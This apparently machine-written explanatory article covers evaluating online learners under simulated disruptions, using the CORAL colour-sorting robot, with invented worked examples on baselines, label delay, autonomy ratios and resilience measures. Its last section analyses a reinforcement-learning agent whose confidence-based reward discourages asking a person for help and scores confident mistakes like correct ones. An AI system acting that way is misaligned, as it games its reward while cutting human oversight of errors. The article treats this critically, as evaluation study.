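The first factor rises from 0 to 1 around t0, and the second falls from 1 to 0 around t1. With midpoints at 500 and 1,500 and a width of 200, the probability of a dark picture is 0.5 at item 500, almost 1 at item 1,000, 0.5 again at item 1,500 and almost 0 at item 2,000. The transitions must be far enough apart for the stream to have a fully disrupted phase. If the second midpoint were at 600, the probability of a dark picture would peak at only 0.53.

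MOA, a free program for experiments on data streams, can generate such streams, as Gomes and Bifet (2017) explain in *Tutorial 5*. The tester chooses a first stream, a second stream, and the midpoint and width of the transition between them, with a width of 1 for an abrupt change. The second stream can contain its own transition, so a tester can build a disruption stream by making A the first stream and a transition from B back to A the second. The inner midpoint is apparently counted from the start of the inner stream, because the tutorial's example with three abrupt changes in 100,000 items sets each change's position to 25,000. For an abrupt disruption from item 500 to item 1,500, the tester would therefore enter 500 as the outer midpoint and 1,000 as the inner one.

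*CapyMOA* (2025) describes a Python library with a simpler notation, in which the tester lists the segments and the changes between them in order. To return the stream to ordinary data, the tester lists the first segment again at the end. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) uses this library for much longer streams, including one that switches among three sets of rules every 5,000 items until each has appeared four times.

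### Control runs

Suppose a learner's accuracy is 90 per cent when the lamps go out, 78 per cent just before they come back on, and 91 per cent at the end of the test. These three accuracies are not enough to show that the learner adapted only partly to the dark or that it then recovered completely, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Accuracy (per cent) | End of steady phase | End of disrupted phase | Start of recovery phase | End of recovery phase |
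|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner on the disruption stream | 90 | 78 | 70 | 91 |
| Same learner, ordinary pictures throughout | 90 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| Same learner, dark pictures throughout | 72 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Frozen copy on the disruption stream | 90 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

The run on ordinary pictures shows how the learner would have done without the disruption. It would have kept improving and reached 95 per cent, so its actual accuracy of 91 per cent is still four points behind.

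The run on dark pictures shows how well this learner can sort in the dark when it has seen nothing else. It reaches only 80 per cent by the end of the disrupted phase, probably because dark pictures contain less information about colour. The disrupted learner's 78 per cent is therefore close to full adaptation. Shaker and Hüllermeier treat performance on B from the start as an upper limit on the learner's eventual performance after the change. In a short test the learner might exceed this limit, because earlier practice on lit cubes could give it a head start.

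Comparing the learning model with a frozen copy separates the effect of learning from the effect of the altered pictures. In the dark, the frozen copy sorts only 45 per cent of the cubes correctly, so learning raised the other model's accuracy by 33 points. When the light returns, the frozen copy goes straight back to 90 per cent while the learning model is at 70, so what the learning model learned in the dark now lowers its accuracy by 20 points. Without this comparison, a tester could not rule out that the first cubes of the recovery phase happened to be difficult.

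A frozen model can also be a serious candidate for deployment. Read and Žliobaitė defend this choice against data-stream researchers who consider it invalid. They mention machine translation, where a user's request does not come with a correct translation for the model to learn from.

Rimawi used a different baseline, running CORAL through the same disruption with only its built-in confidence threshold. He then compared this with three other rules for choosing between the arm and the person. The comparison can show which rule recovers fastest, but not how much of the remaining loss was avoidable, because all four rules faced the disruption and allowed the classifier to learn.

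The controls are most useful if they receive the same items in the same order. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's design, item t of the mixture is always item t of either A or B. So if B is a darkened copy of A, every run receives the same cube at the same moment, and a series of awkward cubes affects all of them.

During a gradual transition it's harder to know what to expect, since a model that suits lit pictures may not suit dark ones. Shaker and Hüllermeier calculate a floor. Let α be the accuracy on A of a model trained on A, and β the accuracy on B of a model trained on B. In the worst case, each model gets everything wrong on the other stream. Choosing the better of the two at each moment would then give an expected accuracy of

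max{λ(t) · α, (1 − λ(t)) · β}.

If α is 0.90 and β is 0.80, the floor at the midpoint is 0.45. This is very pessimistic, because a model trained on lit cubes will usually get some dark ones right. For models that predict numbers, Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest measuring how each model performs on the other stream, and this also works for classification. The frozen copy above sorts 90 per cent of lit pictures and 45 per cent of dark ones correctly, so it should score about 67.5 per cent when the stream contains equal numbers of each. A learner that scored 60 per cent at that point would be well above the floor but would have scored higher if it had stayed frozen.

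### Test-then-train evaluation

In the pseudocode, the model predicts each item before learning from it. This order, called test-then-train evaluation, prevents the model from being scored on an item whose label it has just been given. If the order were reversed, a program that only memorised the latest picture and its label would score 100 per cent in every phase.

The main alternative to test-then-train is the holdout approach, in which the model learns from one block of items and is then tested on the next without learning from it. Shaker and Hüllermeier prefer test-then-train because the holdout approach interrupts learning and can distort the learner's apparent reaction to a change. For example, if training and testing alternate in blocks of 50 items, a learner that must train on 100 dark pictures to adapt will not have done so until at least 150 have arrived.

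Test-then-train evaluation produces a sequence of right and wrong answers, which the tester then has to turn into a curve. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) warns that a running average over the whole stream depends on every earlier prediction. Suppose a model gets 900 of its first 1,000 items right, then only 50 of the next 100 because the lamps have failed. The running average is still 86 per cent, although the model is now wrong half the time.

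One solution is a sliding window, which averages only the most recent items, as in CORAL's window of five. Another is a fading factor, which gradually reduces the weight of older items. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) compares the two. With a fading factor of 0.99, each new item multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.99, which gives an effective window of roughly 100 items. The fading factor produces a smooth curve, whereas a sliding-window average can jump suddenly when a cluster of old errors drops out, even if the model's current performance has not changed.

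### Late and missing labels

Test-then-train evaluation normally assumes that the correct answer arrives immediately after the prediction. Read and Žliobaitė argue that this happens automatically only in forecasting, where tomorrow's temperature is the answer to today's prediction. In most other applications, someone has to provide the answer. Prati and de Faria give the example of fraudulent payments, which a bank may take weeks to confirm.

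*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) simulates label delay with a queue. The model makes a prediction when an item arrives, and the item then waits in the queue until its label is due. The score is based on that first prediction, even if the model has since learned from other items.

When labels are delayed, the model trains on the disrupted items later than they occur. Suppose the lamps are off from item 301 to item 600 and every label arrives 20 items late. During the first 20 dark pictures, the model is still training on pictures of lit cubes. It then trains on dark pictures from item 321 to item 620, continuing for 20 items after the light returns. If the disrupted phase is shorter than the delay, the model doesn't train on any dark pictures until the light is back, when they are more likely to harm than help. A test with immediate labels could therefore be misleading about a system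 whose labels arrive late.

The 2021 survey also describes continuous re-evaluation, which scores the first prediction for an item, any revisions made while the label is pending, and the final prediction made when the label arrives. For CORAL, only the first prediction matters, because the arm has already put the cube in a box by the time any revision is made. Revisions would also matter to a bank that can still stop a suspicious payment.

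Some labels never arrive, and the examples that do get labelled may not be typical. Suppose CORAL is confident about 80 of 100 cubes and gets 76 of them right, but would get only 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy over all 100 cubes would be 86 per cent. But the person labels only the 20 uncertain cubes, so a tester who relied on those labels would estimate the accuracy at 50 per cent. Prati and de Faria warn about this bias and propose a partial correction based on the model's estimated probabilities. A simulation with stored data does not need the correction, because the tester already has every correct label.

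### Random reordering

Stored data may already contain unrecorded changes. If someone moved the camera halfway through collecting CORAL's pictures, a fall in performance could be due to the move rather than the simulated darkness. Shaker and Hüllermeier address this by shuffling the data before they introduce a change, as do Cerqueira and colleagues. Shuffling spreads the pictures from both camera positions throughout the stream, so the simulated disruption should be the only systematic change.

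Shuffling also removes real patterns in time. A supplier might deliver 200 red cubes and then 200 blue ones, and an online learner could get worse at recognizing blue cubes while it sorts the red ones. A shuffled stream would hide this problem. For a model that predicts the next value from recent ones, shuffling destroys the information it needs. Read and Žliobaitė point out that an algorithm given a series in random order can learn its average and variance but not its trend. In such cases a tester could shuffle whole blocks, such as days or deliveries, or keep the original order and start the disruption at a different point in each run.

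Cerqueira and colleagues introduce the change at a random position in each trial, even though they also shuffle the data. A fixed position can favour some models by accident. For instance, a learner that discards its old data every 5,000 items would appear to react instantly if the change always came at item 5,000.

### Repeated runs

The order of the items affects what an online learner learns, so a single run can be misleading. Shaker and Hüllermeier recommend repeating the experiment with many random orders and averaging the curves. This works well when every run switches phase at the same item. With triggered switching, item 150 may be dark in one run and light in another, so the averaged curve mixes the two phases. Averaging can also hide how individual runs recover. If each run recovers suddenly but at a different time, the averaged curve will rise gradually.

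Rimawi ran 100 simulations for each of his four rules. Under darkness, the two rules with the shortest disrupted stretches averaged 115 and 118 items, and CORAL's own rule averaged 138. Whether a gap of three items means anything depends on how much the individual runs varied. Suppose, hypothetically, that the lengths had a standard deviation of 20 items. The standard error of each average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average by chance, would be

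20 / √100 = 2 items.

For the difference between two independent averages, the standard error would be

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 items.

A gap of three items is only slightly larger than this standard error. Even if the two rules were equally fast, a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost three times in ten. The gap of 23 items between the fastest rule and CORAL's own is about eight standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the standard deviation were 5 items, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.7, and even the gap of three items would be convincing. A report of such a test should therefore give the spread of the runs as well as the averages.

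Adding runs reduces the standard error slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 20, a tester would need about 356 runs of each rule to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.5 items, half the three-item gap.

It is often cheaper to pair the runs, giving both rules the same cubes in the same order and analysing the difference within each pair. If an order that slows one rule also tends to slow the other, much of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.75 between the paired lengths, 100 pairs would give a standard error of

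√(2 × 20² × (1 − 0.75)) / √100 ≈ 1.4 items,

which is half the figure for independent runs.

The standard error reflects only what varies between runs. If all the runs use the same photographs and the same darkness filter, even a thousand runs cannot show how the result would change with another camera or a different kind of lamp failure.

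## How are degradation and recovery measured?

To compare models, the tester has to reduce each performance curve to a few numbers. In the CORAL experiments, the curve shows how often the robot manages without help.

### The autonomous classification ratio

The autonomous classification ratio (ACR) is the share of the last few items on which the model was confident enough to act without asking a person. Rimawi's software keeps a queue of five numbers, all zero at the start. It adds a 1 when the arm sorts a cube and a 0 when the person does, and each time it discards the oldest number. The ACR is the sum of the queue divided by five.

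In the invented sequence below, the arm (A) has sorted every recent cube when the lamps go out just before item 3. From then on, the person (P) has to sort some of the cubes.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by | A | A | P | A | P | P | P | P | P | A | A | A |
| ACR | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

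At item 6, for example, the window covers items 2 to 6, and the arm sorted two of them, so the ACR is 0.4. The curve lags behind events. It reaches zero only at item 9, and by item 12 it has risen only to 0.6, although the arm has sorted three cubes in a row. Each request for help also stays in the window for five items, so neighbouring values are closely related.

Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues chose a size of five, which they considered neither too small nor too large, and planned to test others. The dissertation still lists those tests as future work.

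Whether the arm acts depends on the confidence cut-off K, which the classifier's highest probability has to reach. Rimawi's dissertation gives a formula for n classes:

K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For three classes, log₁₀ 3 is about 0.48, which rounds down to 0. The second term is therefore 0.05 and K is about 0.38. The 2024 paper used 0.40, which its authors had found by trial. ACR curves with different cut-offs are not strictly comparable, because raising K lowers the ACR even if the classifier's predictions stay the same.

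Rimawi added the second term to keep the classes' probabilities apart. This works with two classes, since a highest probability of 0.55 leaves 0.45 for the other class, but not with three, where probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 pass the test even though the top two are almost equal. The margin also drops from 0.05 at nine classes to 0.005 at ten.

### From the ratio to a state

Rimawi's software infers the robot's state from the ACR alone, so it can also run on a live system whose operators don't know when a disruption began.

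| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Steady | Begins when the ACR first reaches 1 |
| Degrading | Begins when the ACR falls below 0.5 on its way to 0 |
| Recovering | Begins when the ACR reaches 0 |
| Recovered | The ACR has stayed at or above the acceptance threshold for as long as the steady state lasted |

The acceptance threshold is the lowest ACR in the steady state. When ordinary data return, the same rules apply to any second drop.

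The threshold depends on where the steady state ends. With a window of five, the ACR can change by only 0.2 at a time, so it always passes through 0.2 on its way to zero. If the whole descent belonged to the steady state, the threshold could never be higher than 0.2. The level of 0.5 solves this problem. When the ACR falls below it, the software provisionally marks the end of the steady state, and it cancels the mark if the ACR climbs back. (Anyone who copies the dissertation's pseudocode should reverse two of its checks. It looks for a value below 0.5 before it looks for zero, so the step for zero never runs.)

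A minimum also tends to fall as the steady state gets longer, because there are more chances of an unlucky stretch. Rimawi worries about a threshold close to zero, which would make almost any performance acceptable. He suggests that operators could use the mean or median instead, but the rule for recovery would then have to change as well, because even a healthy model spends much of its time below its own average and would rarely stay above such a threshold for 30 items in a row.

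Under these rules, a model can count as recovered without returning to its earlier performance. If the threshold is 0.40, a robot that asks for help with three out of every five cubes can qualify, even if it needed help with only one in five before the lamps went out.

### The measures in the 2024 run

In the run that Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues describe, the steady state lasted 34 items and its lowest ACR was 0.40. The ACR fell to zero after the lamps went out. Of the 82 ACR values then counted, 23 were below the threshold and 59 were above it. The person sorted 44 of the 82 cubes (0.54).

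The literature on CORAL uses "ratio" in two ways. The 2024 paper divides each count of points by the total, which gives 23/82 = 0.28 below the threshold and 59/82 = 0.72 above it. The dissertation defines a "fluctuation ratio" as the points below divided by the points above, which for this run would be 23/59 = 0.39. Unlike the share below the threshold, the fluctuation ratio can exceed 1. It reached 1.6 in a later experiment with repeated disruptions, which corresponds to a share of 1.6/2.6 = 0.62. The fluctuation ratio is undefined if the ACR never rises above the threshold.

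Both measures improve if the tester waits longer. A run counts as recovered only after a long stretch above the threshold, and every further item above it adds to the favourable count. If the tester had left the lamps off for another 50 items and the ACR had stayed high, the share below the threshold would have dropped from 0.28 to 23/132 = 0.17, although the robot would have recovered no sooner. The dissertation's measure of recovery speed, which divides the length of the recovering state by the length of the whole disruptive state, has the same problem. Counting the items until recovery avoids this problem.

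The 2024 results also look very different depending on the measure. Almost three quarters of the ACR values were acceptable, yet the person sorted more than half of the cubes. The dissertation gives the human share as 0.47 for what is probably the same run, since it also lasted 208 items, but doesn't explain the difference.

### How well does the zero rule detect degradation?

The ACR reaches zero only when the robot asks for help five times in a row. Suppose that each item independently needs help with probability p. The average number of items until five requests in a row is

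(1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p) × p⁵).

Rimawi reports that the person sorted 21 per cent of the cubes in the steady state and 47 per cent in the disruptive state. With p = 0.47, the chance that the person sorts five given cubes in a row is p⁵, or 0.023, and the rule takes about 80 items on average to raise an alarm. With p = 0.21, it takes about 3,100 items. The rule therefore raises few false alarms, but it can be very slow to detect that the robot needs help more than twice as often as before. In a disruption of 60 items, it would miss the change about 48 per cent of the time.

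In practice, requests are not independent. When the lamps go out suddenly, the classifier tends to lose confidence in all the cubes at once, so five requests in a row come much sooner than the formula suggests. The rule can also miss a milder disruption. If the cubes arrive in the order red, green, blue and darkness lowers the classifier's confidence only on red and green ones, every window of five contains at least one blue cube. The ACR then never falls below 0.2, even though two thirds of the cubes require help. Rimawi acknowledges that his model failed to detect some degradations. He describes these cases as rare but asks whether zero is the right trigger.

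A more lenient trigger would react faster but would also raise more false alarms. Under the same independence assumption, a window of five contains three or more requests 44 per cent of the time at the disrupted rate and almost 7 per cent of the time at the steady rate. A longer window separates the two rates better. Ten or more requests in a window of 20 occur 48 per cent of the time at the disrupted rate but only 0.4 per cent of the time at the steady rate. However, the trigger reacts later because a longer window takes longer to fill with disrupted items.

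Data-stream researchers have developed statistical methods for this trade-off, and Cerqueira and colleagues describe several. The Page-Hinkley test signals a change when the accumulated evidence for one crosses a threshold. DDM sets confidence limits around a model's error rate. ADWIN tests for a significant change in an average. The usual measures of such a detector are the average time between false alarms, the average delay before it detects a change, and the share of changes it misses.

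A detector can also look better than it is if the tester judges it by the accuracy of the model it supports. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) points out that such experiments rebuild the classifier after every alarm, which can reward an oversensitive detector. Recovery time and accuracy loss depend on the data as well as the detector. In a disruption-stream test, the tester can measure detection delay directly instead of relying on this indirect evidence.

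### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

The ACR's main weakness is that it measures confidence, so a classifier that is confidently wrong gets a good score. The 2024 version partly protects against this because the software waits for the arm to finish before it adds a 1, which gives the person time to step in if they notice the mistake. The dissertation's pseudocode checks only the confidence.

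Suppose two robots each receive 100 dark cubes. The first sorts 90 of them without help and gets 45 right. The second sorts 60 and gets 57 right. The first robot has the higher average ACR, about 0.90 compared with 0.60, but it has put 45 cubes in the wrong box, while the second has misplaced only three. A tester can see this difference by recording accuracy as well as the ACR, which takes no extra work if the labels are stored.

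Accuracy alone is not enough either, since it doesn't show whether the robot asks for help at the right moments. For that the tester needs to check calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, it is right about 70 per cent of the time on items to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. One common summary sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose the classifier is about 50 per cent confident on 60 dark cubes and right on 48 per cent of them, and about 90 per cent confident on another 40 but right on only 60 per cent. The gaps are 2 and 30 points, and the weighted average is

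0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2 points.

Most of the problem lies in the second group, where the robot is least likely to ask for help.

Good calibration does not make a low cut-off safe. At a confidence of exactly 0.40, a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong 60 per cent of the time, but the arm still acts under the 2024 setting. ACR can therefore be 1 while accuracy is little more than 40 per cent.

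Calibration can also improve while performance stays the same. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) found that a tutorial made people who received AI advice on logical reasoning problems better at judging their own answers, but hardly changed their performance when the advice was misleading. The study tested people, but calibration and performance are just as distinct in a classifier. If software lowered all of CORAL's confidences by the right amount, the robot would ask for help more appropriately without being able to sort any more dark cubes by itself.

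### Depth, duration and area

Engineers who study disrupted systems have more measures to choose from. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, sorts them into four groups: magnitude (such as the deepest drop), duration, area, and rate of decline or recovery. All these measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result considerably.

The accuracies below are invented and cover 500 dark pictures in blocks of 100. The learner's accuracy was 90 per cent when the lamps went out. The two control runs use the same learner, one with only ordinary pictures (reference curve A) and the other with only dark pictures (reference curve B).

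| Accuracy (per cent) | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A, ordinary pictures | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Curve B, dark pictures | 72 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 80 |
| Learner on the disruption stream | 54 | 66 | 72 | 76 | 78 |

Shaker and Hüllermeier measure recovery time from when the learner falls below 95 per cent of curve A to when it reaches 95 per cent of curve B. Here the learner falls below the first limit immediately. It is still below the second limit in the third block, where 95 per cent of 77 is 73.2, but passes it in the fourth, where 95 per cent of 79 is 75.1, so recovery takes about 300 items.

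They divide this duration by the length of the whole stream, so the same 300 items give 0.30 for a stream of 1,000 items and 0.20 for one of 1,500. The number of items is therefore easier to compare between tests. The measured duration also depends on the tolerance. If the threshold were 90 per cent of each curve, the learner would recover in the third block, after about 200 items.

A short recovery time can also be misleading. In complete darkness, curve B would stay at the chance level of about 33 per cent. A learner that guessed would match it immediately, giving a recovery time close to zero. The tester therefore needs to report the level of curve B along with the recovery time.

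Shaker and Hüllermeier measure depth as the learner's largest relative shortfall below whichever of the two reference curves is lower at each moment. In the first block this is (72 − 54)/72 = 25 per cent. Against curve A, it would be (91 − 54)/91 = 41 per cent. Their measure leaves out the part of the drop that comes from the dark pictures being harder, since even a learner trained only on dark pictures would also show it.

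The area between two accuracy curves has a simple meaning, because it is the number of extra mistakes. In the first 100 dark pictures, the learner makes 37 more mistakes than it would have made in the light. Over all five blocks the total is

37 + 26 + 21 + 18 + 16 = 118.

The area between the learner's curve and curve B is 18 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 37. Of the 118 extra mistakes, 37 therefore come from the learner having to switch from light to dark, and the other 81 are the gap between the two reference curves. Faster adaptation could remove most of the 37. The plant would probably need a better camera or a spare lamp to remove many of the 81.

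If there are no control runs, the tester can use performance just before the disruption as the baseline, as Liu does. Let p(t) be performance at time t divided by that baseline. The deepest drop is 1 minus the lowest value of p(t), and the accumulated loss is the average of 1 − p(t), counting any value above the baseline as no loss. In the example, the deepest drop is 1 − 54/90 = 0.40 and the average loss is 0.23. A learner that fell to 54 per cent and stayed there would have the same deepest drop but an average loss of 0.40. A fixed baseline leaves out the improvement the learner would have made in the light, so it gives 104 extra mistakes in this example, compared with 118 against curve A.

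Dividing by the baseline gives unreliable scores when the baseline is low. A model that falls from 10 per cent accuracy to 5 has lost half its performance, but on a small sample the difference could be chance. In an analysis of people playing chess with AI assistance, Liu excluded participants with a baseline below 0.30 from the relative scores and also reported everyone's original results.

Ranking models by relative loss can also put them in the wrong order. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares programs that learned to drive in a simulator and were then tested in difficult weather. In that weather, SRM scored 45 and DrQ scored 23. DrQ would still rank as more robust by relative loss, because it lost about 40 per cent of its original score while SRM, which started from a much higher level, lost about 51 per cent.

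Liu argues that a resilience score means little unless the report also gives the baseline, the disruption, the task and the period of observation. The period matters because the average loss shrinks if the tester keeps recording after the model has recovered.

### Runs that never recover

Some learners never reach the required level. Shaker and Hüllermeier reversed the labels in a stream of 683 breast cancer cases, and neither of the two decision-tree methods recovered. They think the stream was too short for the methods to rebuild their trees. Some of Rimawi's physical runs with CORAL also ended without recovery.

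These runs have no recovery time, but leaving them out of the average is a mistake, as the following example shows. Two learners are each tested in ten runs, with a limit of 100 disrupted items per run. Learner P recovers after 40 items in five runs and after 80 in the other five. Learner Q recovers after 40 items in six runs and never recovers in the other four.

| | Learner P | Learner Q |
|---|---|---|
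| Runs recovered by item 40 | 5 | 6 |
| Runs recovered by item 80 | 10 | 6 |
| Runs recovered by item 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Average recovery time, recovered runs only | 60 | 40 |
| Average, counting unrecovered runs as 100 | 60 | 64 |

Averaging only the recovered runs makes Q seem much faster because it leaves out Q's four worst runs. A learner could improve this average by failing to recover in every run where recovery would have been slow.

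One way to avoid this is to give every unrecovered run a recovery time equal to the limit. This puts P ahead, but Q's average now depends on when the tester stopped. With a limit of 200 items, it would be 104 instead of 64. The tester knows only that the unrecovered runs would have taken longer than the limit to recover, so 64 is a minimum for Q's average.

The number of runs recovered by each point is more informative. It shows that Q is slightly more likely to recover quickly and much more likely never to recover, so an operator can decide which matters more. Rimawi gives the average length of his simulated disruptions but not how many runs, if any, failed to recover.

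Cerqueira and colleagues face the same problem with change detectors, because their measure of delay leaves out the changes a detector missed. They therefore advise reading it together with the share of changes the detector caught. The area of lost performance needs no special rule for unrecovered runs, provided the tester measures it over a fixed period rather than up to recovery.

### Identifying the stages automatically

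Several of these measures depend on where the tester places the boundaries between stages, so two analysts who draw them by hand can get different results from the same performance curve. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena trained classifiers to find the boundaries from the curve alone.

In one study, researchers simulated 457 failures in Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks. In each, one to three of the four transmitters stopped working for 20 or 40 seconds. The performance curve showed the probability that a data packet arrived. The researchers labelled every point on the curve "Plan" (normal operation, before or after the failure), "Absorb" (the failure itself) or "Recover". They then trained four standard types of classifier to assign these labels from the curve's latest 20 values. A filter removed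 isolated errors by replacing each label with the median of five neighbouring ones, which delays the answer by two steps.

All four classifiers identified Plan and Absorb with F1 scores above 97 per cent on 92 simulations they had not seen. Recover was much harder to identify, with a best score of 74 per cent. The classifiers usually mistook it for Absorb. The two are easy to confuse because the label depends partly on when the fault ended, and performance can still be low for a moment after that.

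Strzoda and colleagues then tested the same classifiers, without further training, on 270 simulations of an airport in severe weather. Queues took a long time to clear, and the F1 scores for Recover rose to between 84 and 91 per cent. But the airport's performance also fell more gradually, so the classifiers detected the start of the disruption late.

This delay had very different effects on two measures based on the area under the curve. With the best classifier for each measure, the average error was 1.7 per cent for the area of lost performance and 9.6 per cent for the share of performance retained. Suppose that a disruption lasts 100 steps, with performance averaging 0.95 of normal for the first 20 and 0.50 for the other 80. The loss is 20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.50 = 41, and the share retained is 0.59. If the classifier misses the first 20 steps, the loss barely changes, to 40, but the share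 retained falls to 0.50 because the missed steps had the best performance. The area of lost performance is therefore the safer measure when the start of a disruption is uncertain.

The evidence for this classifier comes only from network simulations with a single disruption followed by full recovery. In a disruption-stream test, the tester already knows when the disruption begins and ends, so the classifier would mainly help to identify the model's state. It would probably work poorly on CORAL without new training data, because recovery in the network simulations starts when the fault ends, whereas CORAL can recover while the lamps are still off and then get worse when they come back on.

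## What happened when a sorting robot was tested this way?

Rimawi used disruption streams to compare four rules for deciding whether CORAL's arm should place a cube or ask the person to do it. He ran each rule once on the physical robot and 200 times in simulation. A reinforcement-learning agent did best by his measures, which did not include whether the cubes ended up in the right boxes.

### The four rules

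CORAL's own rule is its confidence cut-off, which was 0.38 in these experiments.

The other three rules belong to an assistant program, which starts when the autonomous classification ratio (ACR) falls to zero and stops once the classifier's confidence has reached the cut-off five times in a row. While running, the program can overrule the cut-off and make the arm act on a cube the classifier is unsure about. Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues set out two of the rules, a weighted score and a two-player game, in *GResilience* (2023), before trying either on CORAL. Rimawi later added the third, a reinforcement-learning agent. All three rules weigh fast recovery against carbon emissions and human labour.

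**The weighted score** gives each option (act or ask) a single number and picks the higher one. With p as the classifier's highest probability, the score is

0.5 × p × speed + 0.5 × (1 − p) × (requests left + low emissions).

"Speed" is the inverse of the time the option is expected to take, and "low emissions" is the inverse of the carbon dioxide it is expected to cause. "Requests left" is the number of times the robot may still ask the person after taking that option. Rimawi rescales each measure so they can be added together.

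Suppose the arm needs 6 seconds and the person 8, which gives rescaled speeds of 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose also that acting causes a third more emissions than asking, which gives 0.6 and 0.8 for low emissions, and that so many requests remain that both options get about 0.71 for them. The scores are then

act: 0.5 × [0.8p + 1.31(1 − p)]

ask: 0.5 × [0.6p + 1.51(1 − p)]

and the arm acts whenever p is above 0.5. But if the arm needed only 4 seconds, the switching point would fall to about 0.31. With three boxes the highest probability can't be below 0.33, so the arm would always act, however unsure the classifier was.

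This happens because p appears in the scores of both options. It determines how much speed counts relative to greenness, and neither score includes a penalty for putting a cube in the wrong box. Under this rule, a faster arm therefore makes the robot more likely to guess.

**The two-player game** is based on the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game theory problem in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Here, one imaginary player prefers the faster option and the other prefers the greener one. Each player's payoff doubles if both choose the same option. The payoffs below are for the 6-second arm and a confidence of 0.4, with the speed player's listed first.

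| | Greenness player: act | Greenness player: ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed player: act** | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.34 |
| **Speed player: ask** | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.48, 0.68 |

If both choose "act" or both choose "ask", neither can gain by switching alone, so these are the game's two pure equilibria. The program picks the one with the larger combined payoff, which here is "ask", by 1.16 to 1.15. If the confidence were above about 0.42, it would pick "act".

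In a case like this, the game resembles the weighted score because the program still compares two sums. It adds up the two players' payoffs and takes the option with the higher total. The main difference is that the game multiplies the greenness measures together instead of adding them. The formulas also treat human labour in opposite ways, since the weighted score favours the option that leaves more requests in the budget and the game favours the one that leaves fewer. This hardly matters with a hundred requests left but would matter with two.

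**The reinforcement-learning agent** learns from experience which option gives the most reward. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each option in each situation, and it occasionally tries an option at random in case the table is wrong. A situation is a combined total of recent emissions and running times, rounded to two decimal places. The reward is the product of the classifier's confidences since the arm last acted, divided by the number of cubes in that period.

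This reward discourages the agent from asking the person for labels. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.5 on one cube and 0.6 on the next. If the arm acts on the first cube, the count starts again and the second cube earns 0.6. If the agent asks the person about the first cube, the second earns only 0.5 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.15. Asking can still increase the total reward if the person's label makes the classifier more confident about later cubes. However, the agent gets the same reward for a confident mistake as for a correct placement.

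### One physical run for each rule

In each physical run, Rimawi switched off the lamps over the belt after about 30 steady items and later switched them back on. He kept the cube colours, the laboratory lighting and the belt speed the same in all four runs. The table shows the share of cubes that the arm handled in each phase and whether CORAL met his criteria for recovery.

| Rule | Steady | Disrupted | Recovery | Recovered in the dark? | Steady again in the light? |
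|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cut-off | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted score | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.39 | No | No |
| Two-player game | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.58 | Yes | No |

With its own cut-off, CORAL needed much more help in the dark but recovered both times. With the game, it also recovered both times and made about half as many requests for help while the lamps were off. With the weighted score, it never recovered, even after the light came back, which Rimawi attributes to the long training on dark images. With the reinforcement-learning agent, CORAL met the criteria for recovery in the dark almost as soon as the agent took over, and still met them after the agent stopped. When the lamps came back on, performance collapsed again and CORAL did not regain a steady state.

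The agent's autonomy score in the dark was 0.91, meaning that CORAL handled 91 per cent of the cubes by itself, compared with 77 per cent in good light. This is strange if autonomy is supposed to show how well the robot copes, because darkness can't have made the colours easier to recognise. The classifier had more training by then, but the more obvious explanation is that the agent let the arm act more readily.

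The steady phase roughly shows how much the runs differ by chance. No assistant had intervened yet, so CORAL was using its own cut-off in all four runs, but its autonomy still ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. In the 2024 paper on CORAL, Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues attribute the fluctuations in this phase to small changes such as an object's position on the belt. With 30 items and a true share of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.07 even if the items are independent, so a range of 0.10 is unsurprising. The difference in the dark between the weighted score (0.76) and the game (0.74) therefore means very little. The gap between CORAL's own cut-off and the other three rules is harder to attribute to chance.

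CORAL was using its own cut-off again in the recovery phase, so the figures for that phase reflect the after-effects of each rule. The person had to sort 61 per cent of the cubes after the weighted score and 57 per cent after the game, compared with 51 per cent in the run that had used the cut-off throughout. Some of the work saved in the dark was therefore only postponed. If the two phases were equally long, the person's overall share would be 49 per cent with the cut-off, about 42 per cent with either the weighted score or the game, and about 25 per cent with reinforcement learning. Rimawi's measure of human dependency covers only the disrupted phase, where the person's share was 47 per cent with the cut-off, 24 per cent with the weighted score, 26 per cent with the game and 9 per cent with reinforcement learning.

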